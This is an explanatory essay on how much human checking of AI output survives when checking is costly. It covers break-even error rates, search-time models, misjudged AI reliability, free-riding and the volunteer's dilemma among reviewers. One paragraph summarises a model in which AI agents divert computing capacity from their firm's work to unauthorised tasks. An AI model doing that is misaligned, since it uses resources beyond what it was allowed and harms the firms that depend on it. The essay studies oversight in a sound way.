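# How Much Human Checking of AI Output Survives When Checking Is Costly

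## What does it mean for checking to reach an equilibrium?

Checking is the effort of finding out whether work is correct before relying on it. It takes time or money whether or not it finds a mistake. Human checking is a common safeguard for work produced by artificial intelligence (AI), such as a legal memo or a change to a computer program. Where no rule requires it, people check only while they expect catching errors to be worth more to them than the effort. More reliable AI makes checking less worthwhile, because most checks then find nothing. Economists have modeled how much checking remains under those conditions and how many errors get past it. Many of these models use the idea of an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing how much they check, given what everyone else does.

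Suppose a team receives 1,000 AI-drafted briefs a month, ten of which contain one wrong figure each. Fully checking a brief takes five minutes, and a wrong figure that nobody catches takes ten hours to fix. Several people read every brief before it goes out, and any of them could check it. If all of them check, each has a reason to skip it, because the others will catch whatever is wrong and one more check adds almost nothing. If none of them check, ten wrong figures go out every month, and the first person to start checking again saves more time than the checks take. Neither extreme is stable, so the amount of checking may settle somewhere in between.

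Suppose two readers receive the same briefs, one in 100 of which is wrong. Checking a brief takes five minutes, and each reader would lose ten hours to an uncaught error. If the second reader checks one brief in six at random, each check by the first has a one in 120 chance of preventing that loss, because the brief has a one in 100 chance of being wrong and the second reader has a five in six chance of skipping it. The check saves the first reader five minutes on average, exactly as long as it takes, so the first reader gains nothing by checking more or less. When both readers check one brief in six at random, neither gains by changing. This is a mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which people check with some probability between zero and one. The pair could also reach an equilibrium in which the first reader checks every brief and the second checks none, since the second has no reason to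 repeat the first reader's checks and the first can't rely on the second. The second reader is then free-riding, which means relying on checks that others do.

Checking can also settle because it feeds back on the AI's reliability. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a population in which some people ask a language model for facts, some ask and then check the answer, and some learn the facts for themselves. Facts change, and the language model goes out of date unless enough people supply fresh statements for it to learn from. If the cost of checking is low enough, the learners disappear and the population settles into a mix of askers and checkers. When a correct answer is worth 1, learning it costs 0.3 and checking costs 0.07, the paper's formula gives the language model an error rate of 10%, provided the checkers can supply enough fresh knowledge to sustain that accuracy.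 Halving the cost of checking would halve the error rate.

### The terms and the simplest rule

The error rate, q, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, which is 1 percent for the team. The checking cost, k, is the time one full check takes the person who does it, here five minutes. The damage, D, is the loss one error causes when somebody relies on it, whoever bears that loss. Here it is ten hours, or 600 minutes. An escaped error is one that remains in the output after checking and that somebody relies on. The escaped-error rate is the share of all outputs, checked or not, that contain an escaped error.

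The size of k depends as much on the question being checked as on the output. According to *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025), checking whether code passes a specific test takes little effort, while checking whether it fulfils a specification takes a lot. The same program can therefore have a small k for one question and a large k for another, and a team that marks it "checked" may have done only the easier check.

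The simplest rule is to check when the expected damage from an unchecked brief, qD, exceeds the time a check takes, k. For the team, qD is 0.01 × 600, or six minutes, and k is five minutes, so checking is narrowly worthwhile. If the AI improved until it erred once in 200 briefs, the expected damage would fall to three minutes and checking would no longer be worthwhile. The break-even error rate is k/D, or 0.83 percent. This rate depends heavily on D, and ten hours is an assumption. In a survey of 1,150 full-time US employees that Fortune (2025) reported, people spent just under two hours dealing with each piece of "workslop", or low-quality AI-generated work. If D is two hours, the break-even error rate rises to about 4 percent, and checking an AI that errs once in 100 briefs would take more time than it saves.

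Manufacturers used the same arithmetic long before AI. In *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, an undated General Electric paper with notes for slide-rule users, Satterthwaite and Grad calculated a "break-even quality" for batches of parts. In essence, they divided the cost of dealing with each piece in a rejected batch by the damage from a bad piece minus the cost of reworking it. They subtracted the rework cost because a defect still has to be repaired after an inspector catches it. They added that rework often costs more than the complaint it prevents, in which case it is cheaper to leave the defect alone. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reaches a ratio of the same form for AI drafts. When an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and does 600 minutes' worth of damage if missed, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of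 about 0.85 percent.

The rule compares checking with trusting but leaves out the option of not using the output. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), which models scientists with too many papers to read, includes both comparisons. A reader prefers checking a paper to trusting it when the expected damage from trusting it outweighs the effort of checking, and prefers checking it to ignoring it when the expected value of a correct result outweighs that effort. Readers may therefore leave very unreliable work unchecked too, because they would rather ignore it.

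One person who applies the rule to a stream of similar outputs will check all of them or none. The statistician W. E. Deming derived this all-or-nothing result for factory inspection. Papadakis found that practice followed Deming's criterion in several manufacturing examples, and that in several of these the process did not improve enough, over a long period, for full inspection to stop. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a model of workers who decide whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can move a worker from delegating with checks to delegating without them. The simple rule therefore does not explain why a team would check a third of its drafts. The readers may be able to see that only some drafts are risky enough to be worth five minutes, or they may be responding to one another,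 as the two colleagues did.

The reasoning about people who respond to one another owes much to finance. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, considered traders who can either pay for information about an asset or infer some of it from the asset's price. If prices revealed everything, nobody would pay for information, but if nobody paid, someone could gain by buying it. The market therefore settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In the economics of auditing, Townsend (1979) showed in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* that when verifying a project's outcome is costly, the best contract leaves a range of outcomes unaudited, and that random audits can do better than audits on a fixed rule. Inspection games, which set an inspector against someone who may break a rule, began with arms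 control in the 1960s and spread to accounting and environmental surveillance, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) recount in *Inspection games*. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) explain in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* that such a game has no equilibrium in which both sides stick to a single choice, because inspecting is worthwhile only if the other side offends, and offending is worthwhile only if the inspector stays away.

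### What "scrutiny collapses" can mean

Someone who warns that scrutiny of AI is collapsing may mean that people check a smaller share of items, put less effort into each check, are less likely to catch an error in an item they check, or let more errors through. These four quantities need not change together.

The share of outputs checked can fall without anyone working less. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software can do 20 percent of the checking and people have the capacity to do half of the rest, so 60 percent of outputs get checked. If the volume of outputs doubles and the staff stays the same, the share drops to 40 percent. The paper states that this drop does not imply that the outputs have become less reliable.

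Effort per check can be measured in minutes. The chance of catching an error depends on those minutes, on the checker's skill and tools, and on how common errors are, since people searching for a rare target tend to miss it more. The chance that a person catches an error can also differ from the chance that the whole organisation does. In an illustration from Gan and Gan (2026), *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, an organisation's staff check alongside an automated tool. The organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors with the most informative tool and 86.8 percent with the least informative one. But the better tool makes human practice less worth paying for, and the organisation stops paying for it. Until the tool fails, a manager who looks only at errors caught sees only improvement. When it first fails, detection falls to 21.5 percent, compared with 75.0 percent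 at the organisation with the weaker tool.

Escaped errors do the damage, and they can become rarer even as every other measure of scrutiny declines. Lijo's model shows how this can happen when a worker knows the AI's true error rate and searches each draft for as long as the search is worthwhile. If a draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average. The table applies the model's formulas at three error rates, with the same repair cost and damage as before.

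| AI error rate (q) | Drafts checked | Minutes per check | Chance of catching an error | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | all | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | all | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

Between the top row and the middle one, the worker goes from a careful read to a glance of under a minute, but the escaped-error rate does not change. In the bottom row nobody checks anything, yet fewer errors escape than before because there are only five in every thousand drafts. In general, the escaped-error rate is q multiplied by the chance that an error goes uncaught, so it falls whenever q shrinks by a larger factor than that chance grows. From the top row to the bottom one, q falls twentyfold while the chance of a miss rises about twelvefold.

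This is reassuring only if the worker knows q. People decide how much to check based on the error rate they believe, so if they think the AI is better than it is, they check less even though it makes no fewer errors. Lijo tested this with AI reviewers, not people, who checked figures in AI-drafted briefs against company filings. Reviewers who were told that the drafting AI made errors at a tenth of its actual rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. The number of escaped errors can also rise while their rate falls, if the volume of drafts grows enough. A thousand drafts at a rate of 0.85 percent contain eight or nine escaped errors, while ten thousand at 0.5 percent contain fifty.

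### Private and social optimum

D includes everyone's losses, but the person who decides whether to check may bear only some of them. The private optimum is the amount of checking that is best for whoever spends the time on it. The social optimum is the amount that is best when everyone's time and losses are counted. Suppose an uncaught error loses the team two hours and its client eight. A check then saves the team 1.2 minutes on average, and saves the team and client together six minutes. The team will not spend five minutes on it, so the two together lose an average of one minute per brief. The rule "check when qD exceeds k" therefore gives the social optimum, and it describes what a person will choose only if that person bears all the damage.

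Lijo notes that the cost of a missed error frequently falls on someone other than the worker who let it through. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a similar problem across the economy, where unverified deployment becomes "privately rational" for firms that keep the gains from AI agents and spread the risks over everyone else. In one of Gan and Gan's calculations, an organisation spends nothing on maintaining human checking skill unless it bears at least 6.1 percent of the harm from missed errors. That threshold drops to 3.4 percent when failures of the automated checker tend to last.

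Even readers who bear heavy losses from errors themselves can check too little. The two colleagues who each check one brief in six let through about seven of the month's ten wrong figures, because both skip the same brief 25 times in 36. Checking time and expected losses together come to five minutes per brief for each colleague, or ten for the pair. If they had agreed that one of them would check everything, the total would have been five minutes, and no errors would have escaped.

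The social optimum still includes some errors, however. If the AI errs once in 200 briefs and an error does ten hours of total damage, a check takes five minutes and saves three on average, so it makes sense for everyone to let those errors through.

More spending on verification does not always make people better off. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from the firm's work to unauthorised tasks, which risks a loss to everyone. Verification in this model means spending to weaken an agent's incentive to divert capacity, which is broader than reading a draft. If all firms spend more on verification without changing their AI capacity, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This brings back some of the diversion, and human welfare does not necessarily improve. But a small coordinated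 shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can raise human welfare.

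## How much checking pays for the person who does it?

The simple rule of checking when qD exceeds k treats a check as a single step with a fixed cost. But a worker reading an AI draft can stop partway, and finds more errors by reading longer. Lijo models how long the worker chooses to look using a theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. The error is like a ship that may or may not be in a stretch of sea, and the worker has no clue where to look first.

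If the worker searches steadily, they have the same chance of finding a remaining error in every minute. The chance of finding a given error within V minutes is then 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. When κ is five minutes, five minutes of reading finds 63 percent of errors, ten minutes finds 86 percent and fifteen minutes finds 95 percent, but the share never reaches 100 percent.

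### The best time to stop

Repairing an error takes R minutes and missing it loses D minutes, so finding one saves D − R minutes. At the start of a search, the draft contains an error with probability q, and if there is one, the checker finds it at a rate of 1/κ per minute. Each minute of reading therefore saves q(D − R)/κ minutes on average. Reading is not worth starting if this is less than one minute, which happens when q is below the threshold error rate κ/(D − R).

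If the worker plans to read for V minutes, the chance of an undiscovered error falls from q to q × exp(−V/κ), and the value of one more minute falls in the same proportion. If q is above the threshold, the worker should read until one more minute saves exactly one minute. The best checking time is therefore κ × ln(q/threshold), where ln is the natural logarithm.

With the costs in Lijo's earlier example, where κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. If the AI errs in 10 percent of drafts, each minute of reading initially saves almost 12 minutes, and the worker should stop after 12.3 minutes. At an error rate of 2 percent, each minute initially saves 2.4 minutes, and the worker should stop after 4.3 minutes. At 0.5 percent, each minute saves only 0.6 minutes even at first, so the worker should not check at all.

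A worker gains little from finding an error that takes a long time to fix. If the repair took five hours instead of ten minutes, the threshold would double to about 1.7 percent.

### What a better AI changes

The worker stops checking a draft when the chance that an error remains falls to a fixed level, however likely an error was at the start. This is why the escaped-error rate in the earlier table stayed at 0.85 percent until the worker stopped checking altogether. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, the worker saves eight minutes per draft, but the client receives as many wrong drafts as before. The expected total for checking, repairs and damage falls from 18.3 minutes per draft to 9.5, but damage makes up 5.1 minutes in both cases.

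The time saved depends on the ratio between the old and new error rates, so each tenfold cut saves the same 11.5 minutes of checking, as long as the new rate is above the threshold. If the stakes justify checking even an AI that errs once in a thousand drafts, raising accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent saves as much checking time as raising it from 90 to 99 percent, although the latter gain looks far larger on a leaderboard.

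These results depend on several assumptions. A draft has at most one error that matters, and a repair always works. The worker knows the AI's error rate, takes all the damage into account, finds errors at a constant rate, and reads for the planned time even after finding one.

Lijo relaxed some of these assumptions. If the worker stops at the first error found, slightly more errors escape as the AI improves. How the rate of finding errors changes during the read matters more. The worker may find obvious errors early and the rest slowly, or may find few until the material becomes familiar. The table applies the same costs to each case. In the first four rows, five minutes of reading finds 63 percent of errors. In the last row, a five-minute read finds every error, and a shorter read finds a proportional share.

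| How the search works | Escaped-error rate at q = 10% | at q = 2% | at q = 1% | at q = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, worker reads for the planned time | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.85% | 0.5% |
| Constant rate, worker stops at the first error | 0.77% | 0.84% | 0.85% | 0.5% |
| Obvious errors early, the rest slowly | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.67% | 0.40% |
| Little at first, then faster | 0.22% | 0.31% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
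| Five minutes finds everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |

A better AI always means fewer escaped errors if people find the obvious errors first, but it can mean more if the search starts slowly. In that second case, the worker checks for at least 5.6 minutes or not at all, and stops checking when the error rate falls below about 1.3 percent. Improving the AI from just above that rate to just below it raises the escaped-error rate from 0.4 percent to 1.3 percent. The constant escaped-error rate is therefore a special case, and whether it holds for a particular kind of work depends on how people find errors in that work. In Lijo's experiment, AI reviewers that looked up every figure found every planted error, which is closest to the last row.

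### Making errors easier to find

Making checking easier can reduce escaped errors even if better AI does not. Halving κ to two and a half minutes halves the threshold to 0.42 percent and also halves the escaped-error rate. At an error rate of 10 percent, the worker finishes sooner, after 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3. At 1 percent, the worker reads for longer, 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because checking was barely worth starting before and is now more productive.

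Showing workers where to look can make errors easier to find. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document task from financial services, and calculated how much of the output a reviewer would have to inspect to keep the remaining errors to 1 percent of items. The reviewer would have to inspect everything when the AI gave only answers, but just 49 percent, starting with the least confident answers, when it also cited its sources and stated its confidence in each answer. That kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 cases.

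The saving depends on whether the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On summaries of real fund filings, Ahuja found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. A reviewer who relied on it there would skip wrong answers about as often as right ones. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error in the items inspected. The 49 percent is a share of items, so it doesn't directly measure the reviewer's time.

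### When others bear most of the damage

So far the worker has counted all 600 minutes of damage. Suppose instead that nine-tenths of it falls on a client or another department, so the worker loses only 60 minutes to a missed error. Finding an error still takes five minutes and repairing it takes ten. The worker's threshold for checking is now 5/(60 − 10), or 10 percent. If the AI errs in 10 percent of drafts, the worker checks none of them, and the escaped-error rate rises from 0.85 percent to 10 percent.

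The threshold rises almost twelvefold when the worker's share of the damage falls tenfold, because the worker still does all the repairs. If that share were 2.5 percent, or 15 minutes, checking would not save the worker any time even if every draft were wrong. If it were 10 minutes, the worker would gain nothing by repairing an error, even one that somebody else had pointed out.

Reading each draft for 12.3 minutes, the best time overall, would leave the worker about eight minutes worse off than not checking, after counting the worker's own share of the damage it prevents. It would save other people about 49 minutes. A worker with accurate beliefs about the AI could still choose not to check for that long, so better information about its error rate would not help. An employer could change the worker's share through pay, but that raises other problems.

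Workers still do much of the checking when they bear only a moderate share of the damage. A worker who bears half of it has a threshold of 1.7 percent and, with the same AI, reads for 8.8 minutes. This worker misses about twice as many errors as one who bears all the damage.

### Small differences that switch checking on or off

In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker can also do the task by hand, whereas Lijo's worker has already given it to the AI. In the paper's numerical example, the worker gets the task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. A right answer is worth 14 units more to the worker than a wrong one, so giving the task to the AI without checking lowers the expected value of the result by 1.4 units but saves the effort of doing the task.

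Suppose two workers are both poor at finding AI errors. The first would need 1.3 units of effort to do the task by hand, and does so. The second would need 1.5 units, and instead gives the task to the AI and checks nothing. The workers are almost identical, but the first's work is right 75 percent of the time and the second's 65 percent. The employer has more at stake than either worker, because a right answer is worth 26 units more to it than a wrong one.

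A mistaken belief about the AI's accuracy can also make people stop working by hand. If workers think the AI is right 70 percent of the time, an error of five percentage points, the effort at which they stop halves from 1.4 to 0.7 units. Every poor checker whose effort lies between those values then switches to unchecked AI work.

Becoming a better checker can also lower the quality of a worker's output. The paper's formulas imply that a worker for whom the task takes one unit of effort does it by hand until their skill at finding errors reaches a certain level. The worker then gives the task to the AI and immediately starts checking at about three-quarters of the maximum effort. At that point, the checks catch 35 percent of the AI's errors and the finished work is right 74 percent of the time, slightly less often than when the worker did it by hand. Accuracy rises again as checking skill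 improves further.

These switches are sharp partly because each unit of work given to the AI is worth the same to the worker as the last. When the paper adds a penalty that grows with the share of work given to the AI, some workers give it only part of their tasks, and the switch becomes gradual. Time limits have the opposite effect. A worker who no longer has time to do the task by hand and is poor at checking may do best to use the AI's answer unchecked. The paper also finds that checking effort can jump from nothing to a substantial amount when the first few minutes of checking reveal little, as in the slow-starting search above.

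### Knowing when to stop

To follow the stopping rule, a worker needs to know q, κ and D, but can't learn any of them from the draft itself. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh (2026) writes in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* that people generally know when something they are writing is good enough, but find it harder to tell when they have checked enough, because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it might take.

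In the search model, finding no errors in a short read is weak evidence that a draft is correct. If the AI errs in 10 percent of drafts, a worker who has read for five minutes and found nothing still faces about a 4 percent chance that the draft is wrong. After 12.3 minutes with no error found, the chance is slightly under 1 percent. The worker has seen no errors at either point, so one who stops at five minutes for that reason has no way of noticing that the risk is still higher.

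Feigh describes two further burdens of checking that reading time doesn't capture. Finding an error starts a new round of correcting and rechecking, and research on AI suggestions has found that people are less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it takes more work. Checking also offers little visible progress. When the AI usually performs well, most checks find nothing, and people may gradually become less vigilant. In the model, tedium makes a minute of checking count as more than a minute, which raises the threshold and shortens the search. A worker who judges the AI correctly can therefore still check less than the minutes alone would justify.

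### The cost of trusting the AI too much

Suppose the AI errs in 10 percent of drafts but the worker believes it errs in 1 percent. The worker reads each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12.3 minutes, and 8.5 percent of drafts go out with an error instead of 0.85 percent. Including repairs, the worker's own time falls by about 12 minutes per draft, which an employer who only times the work would record as an improvement. But when damage is also counted in minutes, the total rises by 33.5 minutes.

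A worker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, adds κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes to the expected total cost of each draft. The same formula covers overestimates, with m below one. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds seven minutes per draft, about a fifth as much as underestimating it tenfold, because the extra reading catches some errors. Small mistakes add little in either direction. Believing the error rate is half its true value adds 1.5 minutes, and believing it is double adds one.

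Lijo proves that, however errors come to light, a worker who overrates the AI never checks more than one who knows the AI's true error rate, and never lets fewer errors through. The exact amounts, however, depend on the constant-rate search.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model. Their worker divides limited time between doing each project well and taking on more projects. When the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger and more capable AI raises total output. When the worker overrates it, effort per project can fall so far that a larger AI lowers total output over some range. When the worker underrates it, output still rises as the AI grows, but more slowly. Qi and Wang add that an employer who pays for the AI may profit from workers who underrate it, since they take more care over each project and their AI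 use costs less.

Evidence from people is suggestive but harder to interpret. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task just outside what GPT-4, a leading AI model in 2023, did well. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes on average and were right 84.5 percent of the time, while those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have known its limits but checked little because they had little to lose from a mistake. The published data don't show which explanation is right. An experiment could test them by telling people the AI's error rate or varying the consequences of a mistake.

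### Learning the error rate

Too little trust in the AI is easier to correct through experience than too much. A worker who underrates the AI keeps checking, finds fewer errors than expected and can revise the belief. A worker who thinks the error rate is below the threshold for checking stops, and then learns of an error only if its consequences reach them. When most of the damage falls on other people, the worker may never learn of it.

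Brief checks can also make an AI seem more accurate than it is. If κ is five minutes, a worker who spends one minute on each draft finds only 18 percent of the errors. With an AI that errs in 5 percent of drafts, the worker finds an error about once in 110 drafts. A worker who took this for the AI's error rate would put it at 0.9 percent, barely high enough to make checking worthwhile. The true rate justifies almost nine minutes per draft.

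In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) study a related problem. A decision maker supervises a machine through a long series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The decision maker tries to make the best choice in each case while learning about the machine, but finds out whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. A doctor who decides against a biopsy does not get the result that would have tested the machine's advice.

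Under some conditions, the decision maker in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* never works out whether the machine is better, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. The decision maker can also come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. Both failures can happen to a careful person, because someone who makes the best choice in each case has no reason to make a worse one just to learn about the machine, even if the knowledge would improve later decisions.

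A worker can escape the trap by auditing drafts to measure the error rate, including drafts that would not otherwise seem worth checking. Lijo calculates how many audits it takes to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an AI's error rate is below the threshold. If every audited draft is correct, the number is about 3 divided by the threshold, or 352 in the example. If an error did ten times as much damage, the threshold would be about 0.08 percent and the worker would need almost 3,600 audits. A worker who bears only a tenth of the original damage has a threshold of 10 percent and would need only 29.

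These audits have to be far more thorough than ordinary checks, because a draft with a missed error would be counted as clean. With κ at five minutes, finding 99 percent of errors takes 23 minutes per draft, so 352 audits take about 135 hours. A worker would take as long to do ordinary checks on 1,900 drafts from an AI that errs in 2 percent of them. The result holds only for the kind of task the worker audited, and a new version of the AI may have a different error rate.

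Many AI systems that are good enough to leave unchecked would fail the test. An AI that makes an error in one of every 200 drafts has an error rate well below the threshold, but it has only a 17 percent chance of passing 352 audits without an error. For an AI that makes an error in one of every 1,000 drafts, the chance is 70 percent.

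## Does anyone check when others might do it?

Many AI outputs have several readers, and one person's check can protect all of them. When a team shares an AI-written summary of a contract, for example, each member has a reason to wait for a colleague to check it. How much the team checks then depends on what its members expect of one another.

### Paying for what others see for free

Grossman and Stiglitz studied a similar problem in financial markets, where prices reveal information that some traders have paid for. In their model, traders divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, and any trader can pay a fixed cost to learn the predictable part of the risky asset's return in advance. Traders who pay buy more of the asset when the news is good, which pushes up its price. The others see only the price and try to infer the news from it. They can't do so exactly, because they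 don't observe the asset's supply, and a high price may reflect either good news or a shortage.

Paying for information becomes less worthwhile as more traders do it. The price reflects more of the news, so traders who don't pay know almost as much as those who do. Informed traders also profit by buying from uninformed ones when the price is too low and selling to them when it is too high, and there are now fewer uninformed traders. Traders switch between the two groups until both do equally well. At that point the price still can't reflect all of the news, or informed traders would not recover what they paid.

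The equations also show that the price does not reveal a share (exp(2ac) − 1)/n of the variation in the news. Here c is the cost of the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the quality of the information, defined as the variance of the predictable part of the return divided by that of the unpredictable part. If n is 1 and 2ac is 0.1, the price does not reveal about 10.5 percent of the variation. This share is smaller when the information is cheaper or better.

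That formula does not include random changes in supply, which Grossman and Stiglitz call noise. More noise makes the price less informative, so information becomes more valuable and more traders buy it, until the price is exactly as informative as before.

A market without noise has no equilibrium if information is cheap enough for the first buyer to profit from it. If nobody had the information, someone would buy it, but once even a few traders had it, the price would reveal everything they knew and they would stop paying. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that there is a "fundamental conflict" in markets between spreading information efficiently and rewarding people for acquiring it.

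### What carries over to AI

People can take a shared AI output at face value, as uninformed traders take the price, or check whether it is right. The checking cost, k, corresponds to the traders' cost of information. The AI's error rate, q, acts much like noise, because people have more reason to check an AI that errs more often. If people were certain that others' checks had removed every error, none of them would check. If everyone reasons this way, some errors will remain.

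The analogy fails because the rewards for checking differ. An informed trader makes money from other people's mistakes, whereas someone who corrects a figure in a shared summary usually only avoids a loss, and colleagues who did nothing avoid it too. An investor who finds an error in an AI-written report on a company could trade on it before telling anyone, but most people who use AI at work have no way to bet against colleagues who trust it.

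Informed traders reveal what they know by trading, whether they want to or not, but a checker's discovery reaches other people only if the checker tells them or corrects the copy they use. If users all have separate copies and don't share what they find, nobody can free-ride, but each of them has to repeat the same check.

Two recent papers apply the argument to AI, mainly to the production of knowledge. *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models news producers who earn money when readers visit them. An AI that spreads information more efficiently makes it less valuable to learn something before others do. Producers may then create less, and in one example the long-run stock of information falls, which the paper compares to the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox. AI errors slow this process because readers who can't fully rely on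 AI still go to the original sources, but they have less reason to do so as AI becomes more accurate. Kuhle makes the related point that an AI that summarised the research literature perfectly would remove the incentive to add to it, unless independent work earned a reward that repeating the AI's view did not.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet extend the argument to fact-checking, which they describe as a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay. They expect people to do too little of it without public intervention. They also note that people can spend too much on information when they want it only to get ahead of others. This is a concern in financial markets, where one trader's profit may be another's loss, but less so for a shared summary, where everybody gains from a correction.

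### The volunteer's dilemma

Neither paper calculates how likely anyone is to check a particular output. The game in Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) provides a way to do so. In the game, everyone in a group benefits if at least one person does a burdensome task, and everyone loses if nobody does.

Suppose N people rely on the same AI output, and an error that nobody catches costs each of them D. Anyone can check the output at a cost of k. A check always finds the error, and whoever finds it corrects it for everyone. The users all decide whether to check at the same time, without knowing what the others will do.

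Let s be the chance that any one user skips the check. A user who checks pays k. A user who skips it loses D only if the output is wrong and the other N − 1 users skip it too, so the expected loss is qD × s^(N−1). In a mixed equilibrium the two options cost the same, which gives:

s = (k/(qD))^(1/(N−1))

The chance that nobody checks is s^N, or (k/(qD))^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose an AI errs in 1 percent of outputs, a check takes five minutes, and an uncaught error wastes 1,000 minutes of each user's time. A user working alone expects to lose ten minutes by skipping a check, so they always check. With two users, each checks half the time, and 25 percent of outputs go unchecked. With ten users, each checks only 7 percent of the time, and about 46 percent of outputs go unchecked. In very large groups, the unchecked share approaches 50 percent.

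The escaped-error rate is q multiplied by the chance that nobody checks. As the group grows, the exponent N/(N−1) approaches 1, so the escaped-error rate approaches q × k/(qD) = k/D, which is 0.5 percent here. This limit is the same for any AI error rate above k/D. Below that level, nobody checks and every error escapes.

| AI error rate (q) | Escaped-error rate, one user | Two users | Ten users | 100 users |
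|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0.025% | 0.36% | 0.49% |
| 2% | 0% | 0.125% | 0.43% | 0.49% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.25% | 0.46% | 0.50% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

In a large group, a better AI saves checking time but hardly changes the number of errors that escape until q falls below 0.5 percent. Errors plateaued similarly for Lijo's lone worker, who read each draft for less time as the AI improved. Here every check is perfect, and errors escape because people skip checks. In a small group, a better AI can increase the number of errors that escape. If q falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, each of two users goes from checking 95 percent of the time to 50 percent, and ten times as many errors escape.

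Sharing the work also saves the users nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each user expects to lose five minutes per output whether they check or skip, the same as if they checked every output alone. Ten users together expect to lose 50 minutes, although one five-minute check would protect them all. Diekmann likewise found that the mixed equilibrium gives very low payoffs.

These numbers are for a case where each additional user adds another 1,000 minutes of possible damage. If the users instead share a total of 1,000 minutes equally, each of three users expects to lose only 3.3 minutes by leaving the output unchecked. A check takes longer than that, so nobody checks.

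*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that even when only one of the people who offer has to do the work, the chance that nobody offers rises with the size of the group. A team that asks "who can check this?" and picks one of the replies could therefore end up without a checker.

Real groups often do better than the game predicts. Experiments have not confirmed the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer, and *Let George Do It* points out that many large groups have overcome free-riding. The game leaves out conscience and reputation and treats all users as identical. In practice, one user may know the contract well enough to check the summary in a minute, and the others may expect that person to do it.

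### Reviewers in sequence

Organisations often have people review work one after another, which changes the outcome if later reviewers can see what earlier ones did. Suppose the first of two reviewers skips the check in the example above. The second sees this and expects to lose ten minutes by skipping it too, so they check. The first reviewer can predict this and leaves the work to the second, so the work is checked exactly once and no error gets through. In a longer chain, the last reviewer does the checking.

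This works only if the last reviewer knows that nobody else has checked. A signature isn't enough if it shows only that somebody opened the file. If reviewers can't tell a real check from a glance, they face the volunteer's dilemma again.

Two reviewers may sign off on an output that only one of them has checked, even when both are behaving sensibly. If the first reviewer finds 90 percent of errors, only one output in 1,000 is still wrong, and checking each output again would save the second reviewer one minute on average. A five-minute second check is worth the time only if the first reviewer misses more than half of all errors.

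Psychologists say people are social loafing when they put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) use this definition in *Lean back or lean in?*, which studies people who inspect circuit boards after a robot has. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews earlier experiments in which people monitored automated systems. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. Two studies of a chemical plant task tracked how often people checked the automation, and found that each person checked less when working in a pair. In one, a pair together checked no more of the automated decisions than one person working alone.

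The volunteer's dilemma makes an even worse prediction, that two users together will check fewer outputs than one would alone. However, the people in these experiments worked at the same time rather than in sequence. Most research on the subject has used the same arrangement, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who can see a colleague's completed work.

### Learning, asking and checking

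The volunteer's dilemma treats the AI's error rate as fixed, but in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* it depends on how many people check, because each version of a language model is trained on what people write. The November 2026 paper builds on a paradox that Alan Rogers described in 1988. Copying other people takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until the copied knowledge is so out of date that copiers do no better than learners.

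In the model, a correct answer is worth 1. People who learn a fact for themselves are always right but give up c to do so, so they gain 1 − c. People who ask the language model give up nothing and are right as often as it is. If these are the only options, people move towards whichever gains them more until the language model's accuracy settles at 1 − c. When c is 0.4, its accuracy is 0.6, and everyone gains 0.6 on average, the same as they would without the language model.

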